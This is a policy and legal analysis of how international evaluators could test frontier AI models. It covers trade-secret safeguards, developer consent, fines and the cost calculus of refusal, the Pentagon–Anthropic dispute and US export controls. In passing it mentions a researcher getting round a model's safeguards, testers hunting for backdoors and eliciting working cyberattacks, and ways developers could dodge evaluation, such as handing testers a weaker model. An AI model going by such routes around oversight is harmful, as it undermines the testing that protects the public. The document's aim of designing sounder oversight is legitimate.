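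Investment tribunals have often accepted public-interest regulation made in good faith. In 2016, Philip Morris lost its challenge to Uruguay's cigarette packaging rules, which restricted its use of its trademarks. The tribunal found the rules were a valid use of the state's power to protect public health. A testing law that applied equally to domestic and foreign-owned developers would be in a similar position. The government's position would be weaker if it tested only foreign-owned companies, or if officials gave a foreign company's secrets to a local competitor.

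The countries where most developers are based have few investment treaties with each other. The United States has no bilateral investment treaty in force with either Britain or China, so Alphabet could not bring an investment treaty claim directly against Britain over a test of Google DeepMind's models. It could try to restructure its ownership through a third country, as Philip Morris did before challenging Australia's tobacco rules. A tribunal dismissed that case in 2015 as an abuse of rights because the company had reorganised when the dispute was already foreseeable. States could settle the matter by agreeing in the testing treaty that ordinary compliance with it does not breach their investment treaties.

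### Staff whom a developer cannot sue

A developer might have nobody to sue if one of the evaluator's staff leaked its model, whereas a prosecutor could charge an American official who did the same. International officials usually have immunity for their official acts, so that governments cannot use their courts to put pressure on them. In the hypothetical, some of the staff are citizens of B, whose intelligence services would be very interested in what they saw. A tester could memorise a training method, return to B and never appear before a court.

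The Chemical Weapons Convention protects trade secrets mostly by limiting what inspectors learn. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the organisation may require only the minimum information it needs. Inspectors may not record information they notice by chance that is unrelated to compliance. Staff see confidential information only if they need it for their work, and some documents can stay locked up at the plant.

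Staff must never disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, even after they leave. They also sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. Five years would outlast the commercial life of most models, although some training methods could still be useful then. The organisation must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities there.

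Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, the Director-General of the OPCW must investigate if there are sufficient signs of a leak or a state alleges one, and can discipline the person responsible. In serious cases the Director-General may waive the person's immunity so that a court can hear the case, but the annex gives neither the company nor its government a way to force a waiver. Before the convention came into force, the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW still had to discuss how national courts would deal with such a case and had not settled whether anyone would compensate the victims.

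The annex gives companies much less protection than it gives states. It exempts the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff. A special commission hears disputes about breaches that involve both a state and the organisation, and the member states appointed 20 people to it in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (1997). Under the annex, a company cannot bring its own case to the commission and has to persuade its government to act. The state or the Director-General, not the company, decides whether to mark information as confidential.

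An AI testing treaty could improve on this by letting developers mark their own secrets and file complaints. It could also require the evaluator's head to waive immunity whenever an independent panel found good evidence of a deliberate leak. A waiver would help against a tester in N or A, but B would be unlikely to prosecute or extradite someone who had been working for it.

### The American compensation statute

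Congress gave American companies much of the protection that the convention lacks. The 1998 statute requires the United States to pay when an OPCW inspector takes a company's property without compensation. This goes further than ordinary takings law, under which the government is usually liable only for acts it has authorised. The statute treats anything an inspector does "under the color of" the convention as an act of the United States for a public purpose. The inspector's immunity doesn't block the claim, because the company sues the United States, which can't claim sovereign immunity.

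The company must warn the American national authority at least a year before it files a claim for a taking, and the authority spends that time seeking redress through diplomacy and other means. The case then goes to the Court of Federal Claims, or to a district court if it is worth $10,000 or less. The company has to present enough evidence for a court to find that inspectors divulged or took its secrets without authorisation. If it does, the government has to disprove the claim.

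That rule would greatly help an AI developer, since leaks of training methods leave little evidence. The court must also consider whether similar technology appeared elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. This makes sense for an unusual chemical process, but competing AI developers often reach similar results within months of each other without any theft, so a rival's new model would prove little on its own. Stolen weights would be easier to identify because a copy would match the original.

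The statute then tries to recover the money from whoever caused the loss:

- The Attorney General can sue a foreign country that directed one of its nationals to leak secrets and then refused to reimburse the United States.
- American companies can sue the foreign firms or individuals that received or used what the inspectors took.
- An inspector whose actions made the United States liable faces sanctions for at least ten years, as does anyone who knowingly helped to disclose the secrets. The sanctions include blocking assets.
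- A foreign government that knowingly helped faces sanctions for at least five years, including a ban on American arms sales, though the President can waive them for national security.

Full repayment can end the sanctions early. The Secretary of State must also deny visas to people who trade in stolen American secrets of this kind, and to their spouses and minor children.

The statute also protects information that the American government holds. A later section of the U.S. Code exempts companies' secrets from freedom-of-information requests. Officials who want to disclose a secret in the national interest must normally give the company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if it objects. An official who wilfully discloses a secret without authority can go to prison for up to five years. These rules formally apply to the OPCW's staff too, but a prosecutor would presumably need the Director-General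 to waive their immunity first.

Copying this arrangement for AI would let A reassure its developer without asking B or N to change anything. But A's taxpayers would have to cover losses from B's espionage, and the weights of a leading model could cost billions of dollars to replace. B might also object, because a president can impose the sanctions on another government after finding "persuasive information", without proving anything in court. A could therefore use an alleged leak as an excuse to punish B. A treaty could reduce that risk by having a neutral panel decide whether a leak had occurred.

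### What each safeguard costs the test

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it costs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on the developer's premises | Weights and test records, which never leave the building | The developer may watch the testers and learn their questions |
| No transfer of weights | Weights, against thieves who break into the evaluator's systems | Testers can't alter the model in private or repeat a test later |
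| Vetted staff | Training methods and unreleased capabilities, against spies | Fewer qualified testers, and less trust from any state whose nationals A excludes |
| Bond or insurance | The developer's finances, after a leak | Nothing directly, but somebody has to fund it |

A ban on transferring weights is probably the best compromise for most tests. It prevents the loss that nobody can reverse, and testers can do most of their work on the developer's machines if they have enough time and access. The ban most hinders searches for backdoors, where testers may need to examine the weights for weeks with tools they don't want the developer to see. If the agency in MIRI's draft tested models at its own facilities, as *Article XIII* allows, it would have to protect many developers' weights in one place, which would be an extremely attractive target.

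To be fair to the evaluator, a developer that hosts testing on its premises should provide machines that its employees can't monitor during the test. An independent technician could keep sealed security logs, which a court or panel could open after a leak to see who had entered the system. This would address CCIA Europe's worry about switching off all records, while keeping the test questions hidden from the developer.

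Vetting is hardest when the developer is in state A and the evaluator has staff from a rival state, B. A would like to exclude all of B's nationals, but B might then suspect that the evaluator had missed something. Dividing the work could satisfy both states. B's nationals could help write the tests and check the results, while only staff from third countries worked inside the developer's building. B's nationals would still learn something about the model's capabilities from the results, so the treaty would have to specify in advance how much detail they could see.

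The evaluator could also borrow a rule from the Commission's procedures for outside lawyers and experts who read its confidential files. Any of them who takes a job with the company under investigation or its competitors within three years of the case ending must tell the Commission, and so must the company. A testing treaty could go further and ban such jobs for a year or two. The ban would make recruitment harder, because many good testers expect to work for a developer eventually.

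A bond would make the other protections more credible, although money can't restore a secret. A and B could each pay into a fund in N that compensated developers when a neutral panel found that a leak had probably come from the evaluator. The developer would not have to overcome anyone's immunity or wait for its government to negotiate, and B would lose its deposit if its own agent was responsible. The treaty would have to cap the payments, since no fund could cover the full value of a leading developer's technology. Private insurance might cover smaller losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach, but it would be less reliable against theft by a government because cyber insurers often exclude state-backed attacks.

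## Company consent, and what follows when a company refuses

A developer that trusts the evaluator's safeguards may agree to submit its model, which makes a legal order unnecessary. American and British officials test frontier models almost entirely with this kind of consent. But a company can later withdraw its consent, and the consequences depend on whether it made a promise that a court or regulator can enforce.

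### What consent allows

A developer's consent allows an evaluator to do things that would otherwise be crimes or violate the developer's rights. A tester who accessed a company's servers without permission could commit a computer crime, and copying the weights could be theft of a trade secret. In the United States, consent also removes the need for a warrant. Consent must come from someone with authority to give it, and it covers only what that person agreed to. For example, a developer that allows remote querying has not agreed to let the evaluator download the weights, even if a badly configured connection makes that possible.

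Officials can press a company hard without invalidating its consent, but they can't claim a power they lack. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), police told a woman they had a warrant to search her house, and she let them in. The US Supreme Court held that this was not consent. Submission under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary, so if an official told a developer that it was required, a court might likewise disregard the developer's agreement.

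A company can usually withdraw simple permission at any time. A contract gives the evaluator more protection because it can sue if the company breaks it. However, courts generally award money for a broken contract, and an evaluator that had lost only the chance to run a test would struggle to prove a financial loss. A contract meant to secure access should therefore let an arbitrator order the company to allow the test.

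In the hypothetical, A could carry out its treaty duty for as long as the developer consented. If the developer withdrew consent halfway through a test, A would breach a promise to "provide" access and would have no power to restore access.

### Voluntary testing in 2026

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic made testing agreements with CAISI in 2024. They had renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities by the time Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The Next Web describes all five agreements as voluntary commitments, not contracts, and the companies can leave at any time. The developer decides which model to offer and when. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement while suing the Pentagon, so a company can cooperate with one part of a government while resisting another.

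Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on consent. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its testing partnerships with the British and American institutes have led to concrete improvements to its systems, which helps explain why developers agree. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given the British institute that access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has likewise had to negotiate with Anthropic.

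On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its main terms, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legal duty.

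The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company therefore picks its own auditor to check its controls, so a signatory could keep its promise without submitting any particular model for testing. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

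Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further. On 12 September Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started receiving this access and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

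OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements give them less access than an employee has. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI limits them to agreed claims, models and periods, and chooses which employees they may talk to. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unflattering.

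Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so. METR has more freedom, because it can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that these terms break Altman's September pledge. That seems right, since few employees would need their employer's formal confirmation before relying on what a colleague told them.

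| Arrangement | Who chooses the model, version and timing | Can the company end it at will? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | The developer, in talks with CAISI | Yes | Nobody |
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer, in talks with the institute | Apparently yes | Nobody, under current statutes |
| White House accord | The developer, with an auditor it picks | Yes | Nobody |
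| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic decides whom to admit; evaluators can then look widely | Probably, subject to any contract | At most, the evaluators |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI and each assessor agree the scope | It can decline to renew after the pilots | At most, the assessors, through a dispute procedure |

When a model is tested matters as much as which model is tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release could not have caught July's Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also cause harm inside the company before anyone outside has used it. Apollo sells evaluation work, so it has an interest in this argument, but the incident supports it.

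### How a promise can become a duty

Deception law is the most general way to enforce a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against American companies that mislead consumers. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) suggests that this power could apply if OpenAI did not follow its stated policy for classifying risks. The same reasoning would cover a developer that advertised outside testing of every model and then skipped one. The claim must be specific enough to be false and important enough to affect what customers do, so a promise to "work with" evaluators is probably too vague.

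The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek large fines if the company later violates it. Facebook settled a case about its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to regular outside assessments for 20 years. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. A similar settlement could make a developer's voluntary testing compulsory for decades.

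California can already enforce some promises directly. Under its frontier AI law, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promised access for outside evaluators, the attorney general could sue a developer that kept them out. The developer could still remove the promise by publishing a revised framework and its reasons for the change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the definitions of risk in both the Californian law and the EU AI Act, so a promise in it could interest regulators in both places.

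Promises made to a regulator are harder to abandon. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from the company on safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that these commitments cover how quickly OpenAI resumes training after an incident. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A settlement could require evaluation, but California would have no reason to choose an evaluator in N unless the parties proposed one.

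Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, which added public investors to the audience for its promises. A listed company that misleads investors about its safety testing risks lawsuits from shareholders and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This is sensible legal advice, but developers who follow it may make vaguer promises.

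Government buyers can also require testing in a purchase contract. A supplier that refused could lose the contract, and one that falsely certified compliance could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. But procurement applies only to companies that want government business, and usually only to the model they are selling.

A licence condition covers more companies, because a company can't operate without a licence. American nuclear power plants, for example, accept resident government inspectors as part of their licensing. No government yet requires a licence to train a frontier model, so none can make consent to evaluation a condition of one.

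A market-access condition allows a product to be sold in a territory only if it meets a stated requirement, and it does not need the home state's help. In the hypothetical, B could refuse to admit any model without a certificate from the evaluator in N. The developer in A would then have to consent to testing or give up B's customers. China already requires providers to submit public chatbots to its own officials before launch. However, the developer can avoid testing by keeping a model out of B's market, and the models that worry B most may be ones that nobody plans to sell there.

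### The steps after a refusal

| Step | Where it exists today | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Everywhere | A company may decline |
| Formal order to submit a model | EU, for models on its market; China, for most public generative services | The US and UK have no general power over frontier models |
| Court warrant or injunction | US courts can enforce subpoenas under section 705 of the Defense Production Act; British judges can back Ofcom's online safety powers | No American or British statute on frontier testing for a judge to apply |
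| Fine | EU, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; UK, up to 10% or £18 million for online services; US, up to $10,000 under section 705; China, modest fines | American fines are trivial for a frontier developer |
| Withdrawal from the market | EU and China | Copies of open-weight models stay in circulation |
| Liability of executives | US, up to a year in prison under section 705; UK, for some senior managers of online services | The EU AI Act's fines for models fall on companies |

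The order of these steps can vary. The European Commission can order access without going to a judge and could restrict a model before imposing a fine. An American agency with a testing statute would have to let a judge review its order before punishing a refusal.

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can be more effective than a large fixed fine. If a company disobeys, a judge can hold it in contempt, raise daily fines until it complies, and jail the people responsible. A court could also forbid the developer to release the model until the evaluator has finished.

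Personal liability changes executives' incentives because shareholders ultimately pay a company's fines. It works best when the law identifies one person who can grant access. Ofcom can make an online service name a senior manager, who can then face prosecution if the company ignores certain demands for information. A testing statute could borrow that rule, with a defence for a manager who took all reasonable steps. The rule would do little against an executive in another country whose government declined to extradite.

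### When refusal pays

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, or about eleven days' sales.

Whether that is enough depends on what submission would cost. Refusing makes financial sense when

*L × S + D > p × F + M*

where *L* is the chance that testing leaks the developer's secrets, *S* is what those secrets are worth, and *D* is the profit lost because of what the test finds. On the other side, *p* is the chance of a fine, *F* is its size, and *M* is the profit lost while the developer is out of the market.

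Suppose the €20 billion developer makes €4 billion of its sales in the EU and keeps half of that as profit. Its secrets are worth €10 billion, and it puts the chance of a leak at 2%, so the expected loss from a leak is €200 million. If its own tests have found nothing alarming, *D* is zero. A second developer is identical except that it expects the evaluator to find a dangerous ability and the resulting safeguards to cost it €1 billion in profit. All these figures except the fine are invented.

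| | Cost of submitting | Cost of refusing: maximum fine only | Cost of refusing: fine and six months out of the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with nothing to hide | €200 million | €600 million | €1.6 billion |
| Developer expecting an alarming result | €1.2 billion | €600 million | €1.6 billion |

The fine alone is enough to make the developer with the least to hide submit its model, unless it thinks the chance of a leak is above 6%. That threshold falls to 3% if the developer sees only a 50% chance of the maximum fine. Good security at the evaluator therefore protects the developer and gives it less reason to refuse.

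The developer with the alarming result saves €600 million by refusing. Losing the whole EU market costs it about €167 million a month, so the losses exceed the savings after roughly three and a half months. If the Commission withdraws only one model, which earns half of the EU profit, this takes about seven months. A frontier model may not stay competitive for much longer than that, so the Commission would have to act quickly.

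Daily fines put less pressure on a company than they appear to. At the FRONTIER Act's proposed maximum of $1 million a day, fines would take more than three years to match this developer's €1.2 billion cost of submitting, ignoring exchange rates. The contempt powers behind the Act would matter more. Section 705's $10,000 fine would not affect the developer's decision.

A turnover-based fine is also weak against a new laboratory with rich investors and few customers. A laboratory that had raised €5 billion and sold €100 million of services would face a maximum fine of €15 million. Legislators could instead base the fine on spending on computing power, which is a better guide to how much is at stake.

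The easiest remedy may be to remove the advantage of hiding a bad result. If B's law treated an unsubmitted model as having failed the test, a developer that refused would face the same restrictions as one that submitted a dangerous model, plus a fine. The rule would be harsh on a developer that refused for a good reason, such as poor security at the evaluator, so it would need an exception that a court could apply quickly.

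### Ways round the duty

A developer could move its weights to a data centre abroad. This might defeat a warrant that names a building, but not an order addressed to the company, as long as its directors or assets remain within the home state's jurisdiction. The move could also be difficult, because running a frontier model takes a large cluster of advanced chips, and the home state's export controls may cover both the chips and the weights.

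Not launching in a territory is easier and legal. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. In the example, keeping one model out of the EU costs the developer about €83 million a month and avoids any fine. This costs less than submitting the model and getting an alarming result, unless the developer withholds it for more than 14 months.

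A state with a large market could respond by applying its condition to the whole company, barring a developer from selling any of its models there if it withheld even one frontier model from the evaluator. In the example, staying out of the EU would then cost twice as much. A developer with little business in that state would not care, and a state with a small market might lose access to useful products.

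The developer could also offer an older version. It might sell last year's model in the EU while using a stronger one at home, or give testers an early copy that lacks the final model's abilities. Fingerprints of the weights would show whether the evaluator had received the declared model, but not whether that model was the developer's most capable. A statute should therefore refer to the most capable model the developer has trained or uses internally, and require an executive to certify which one that is.

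None of these manoeuvres works once a developer has published a model's weights, because an evaluator can test its own copy without anyone's consent. It can train the model further to draw out hidden abilities, and nobody can revoke its access. Licence terms may impose conditions, but a government can legislate to override them for safety testing in its own territory. The evaluator still can't see training records or unpublished versions of the model.

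An evaluator could test a closed model that is on sale by opening an ordinary customer account. The account gives access only to the public version, and the developer can close it if the terms of service forbid the tests.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US government penalised Anthropic for refusing to allow certain military uses of its models, though no law required the company to agree. According to Anthropic's account, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using the company's model Claude in March 2025 and insisted that September that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare but dropped its other restrictions.

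Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Within days he instead designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 27 February 2026 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic and threatened the company's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The formal notices relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

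In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She also thought Hegseth's plan to compel the company to provide its technology undermined the claim that the technology was dangerous to use.

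The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block military tasks. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the statute covers. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

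According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has confirmed. The company still raised $81.3 billion in its November share listing. Such a penalty would be far more dangerous for a developer that depended on military customers.

Lin's reasoning would protect a developer if officials retaliated against it for publicly criticising a testing programme, but would help less if it simply declined to be tested and lost a contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the Pentagon could argue that a developer's refusal, whatever the motive, left it unable to rule out hidden restrictions in the model. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the court the decision exposes American companies to punishment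 for refusing Pentagon demands. Even on the government's reading, the power covers only defence purchasing, so it could put pressure on a developer but not get an evaluator in N access to a model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so both rulings still stand.

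## When a home state's own law blocks submission

A developer may need its own government's permission to let an outside body test its model. The evaluator may be abroad or employ foreigners, and many states restrict what their companies can share with either. The main obstacle in the United States is export control. A Chinese developer would also have to comply with laws on state secrets and data. Breaking such rules can be a crime, so a company will usually obey them even if it has promised an evaluator access.

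### What American law counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the main American rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

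Sending something out of the United States is an export, whether by ship or by email. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* also counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person there. This is called a deemed export, because the law treats the information as sent to that person's country. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the company has exported them to China. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, American citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status are not foreign persons.

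A release can happen without anyone handing over a file. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways it can occur, so on-site testing may involve a release.

The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers model weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats the weights as the controlled technology itself, while Mark and Scher, writing on free speech, compared them to object code. If BIS accepted that comparison, a foreign tester could study the weights inside the United States without a licence, but sending them abroad would still be an export.

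The Biden administration added an entry for model weights to the list of controlled items in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. BIS formally did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the entry for weights is gone. An American developer therefore does not seem to need a licence to send weights to most countries. But the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company at any time by writing to it.

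Officials call this an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department uses such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It does not publish the letters or ask for comments beforehand.

### The letters of June 2026

Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, in April 2026. It limited access to about 40 organisations, none of them from the EU, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). In June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, and kept Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, for selected institutions.

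In a letter that reached Anthropic on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before giving either of two models to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, even those in the United States. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

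According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, officials acted after an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on the finding. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed the flaw's seriousness, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

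On 26 June Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, so Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under restriction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Lutnick also reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

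A customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. No court appears to have ruled on that argument before the withdrawal, so the department could issue a similar order again.

### How long ENISA waited, and why

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent months trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for it, and Commission officials travelled to San Francisco late that month to discuss terms. Anthropic offered access around 1 June. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the two sides then still had to agree on how the Europeans would keep the model secure.

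The American letter arrived in the middle of this. ENISA kept a planned June meeting with Anthropic, but The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that the talks turned to whether the company could keep its offer without breaking the American order. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1.

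| Period | Length | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| April to about 1 June | Up to two months | Anthropic had not offered access to any EU body |
| 1–12 June | 11 days | Terms for secure access |
| 12–30 June | 18 days | The American licence requirement, with terms still open |
| 30 June–10 September | 72 days | Terms of access, and perhaps informal American limits |

The licence requirement was in force for 18 of the 101 days between the offer and the confirmation. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access, with the American restrictions as a further complication. On this evidence, the company's terms delayed access more than the government's order did.

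The last 72 days are harder to attribute to a legal bar. Techzine reports that Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations after 30 June, and Business Standard reports that foreign institutions' access remained unresolved. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models. A company in that position might well wait for approval from Washington that no law required.

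OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached ENISA within about a week of its 3 September release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. This suggests a willing company can submit a model quickly when no order stops it, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which never put Mythos on general sale.

Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1, even though no licence requirement was in force. It had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. ECO reports that Anthropic refused to submit Mythos 5.1, and that British officials feared American companies were becoming more guarded with foreign institutions. An export exemption would not have helped the institute, which needed a right to the model as well as permission to receive it.

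### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on one provision of the Export Control Reform Act and one of the regulations under it. Lawyers have objected to both.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to Mondaq, the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. To count as technology, something must be information needed for some other controlled item, and Lutnick did not name one. The Act also requires the government to consult other agencies and notify the public before it identifies a technology for control. In a letter on 18 June, four House members from both parties, including Jay Obernolte, asked Lutnick whether he had taken these steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

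The other ground, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited this risk, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mondaq accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern some basis. But the requirement covered every foreign person worldwide, so a British tester needed a licence just as a Russian one did, and Mondaq calls that scope unprecedented.

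The government could reply that spies would have evaded a narrower order, because they can open accounts from any country. That argument is fair for ordinary customers but weak for an international evaluator, whose address and staff the government would know.

Both objections seem strong enough to give a developer a real chance in court. But Anthropic obeyed within hours, so an evaluator would have lost its access that same evening, and a court victory months later would have come too late for the test.

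### Whether answering a query is an export

Even if BIS may control a model, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a foreigner's question probably doesn't export it. The user sees only the reply, not the weights, architecture or source code. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

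Congress has acted as though the law needed changing. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access, but the bill had not become law by mid-November.

The government has two possible answers. The first is that competitors can train an imitation on a model's replies, a process called distillation, so access gradually gives away the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations still exempt object code. The argument is weaker still against an evaluator, since a treaty could cap its queries well below the number distillation needs.

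The other answer is that the replies themselves may be controlled technology. Rozenshtein notes that "technology" includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and that software for cyberattacks can be such an item. This reading causes more trouble for evaluators than for ordinary customers, because evaluators spend weeks trying to get a working attack from the model, which customers rarely request. An evaluator in N who succeeds may be holding a controlled export.

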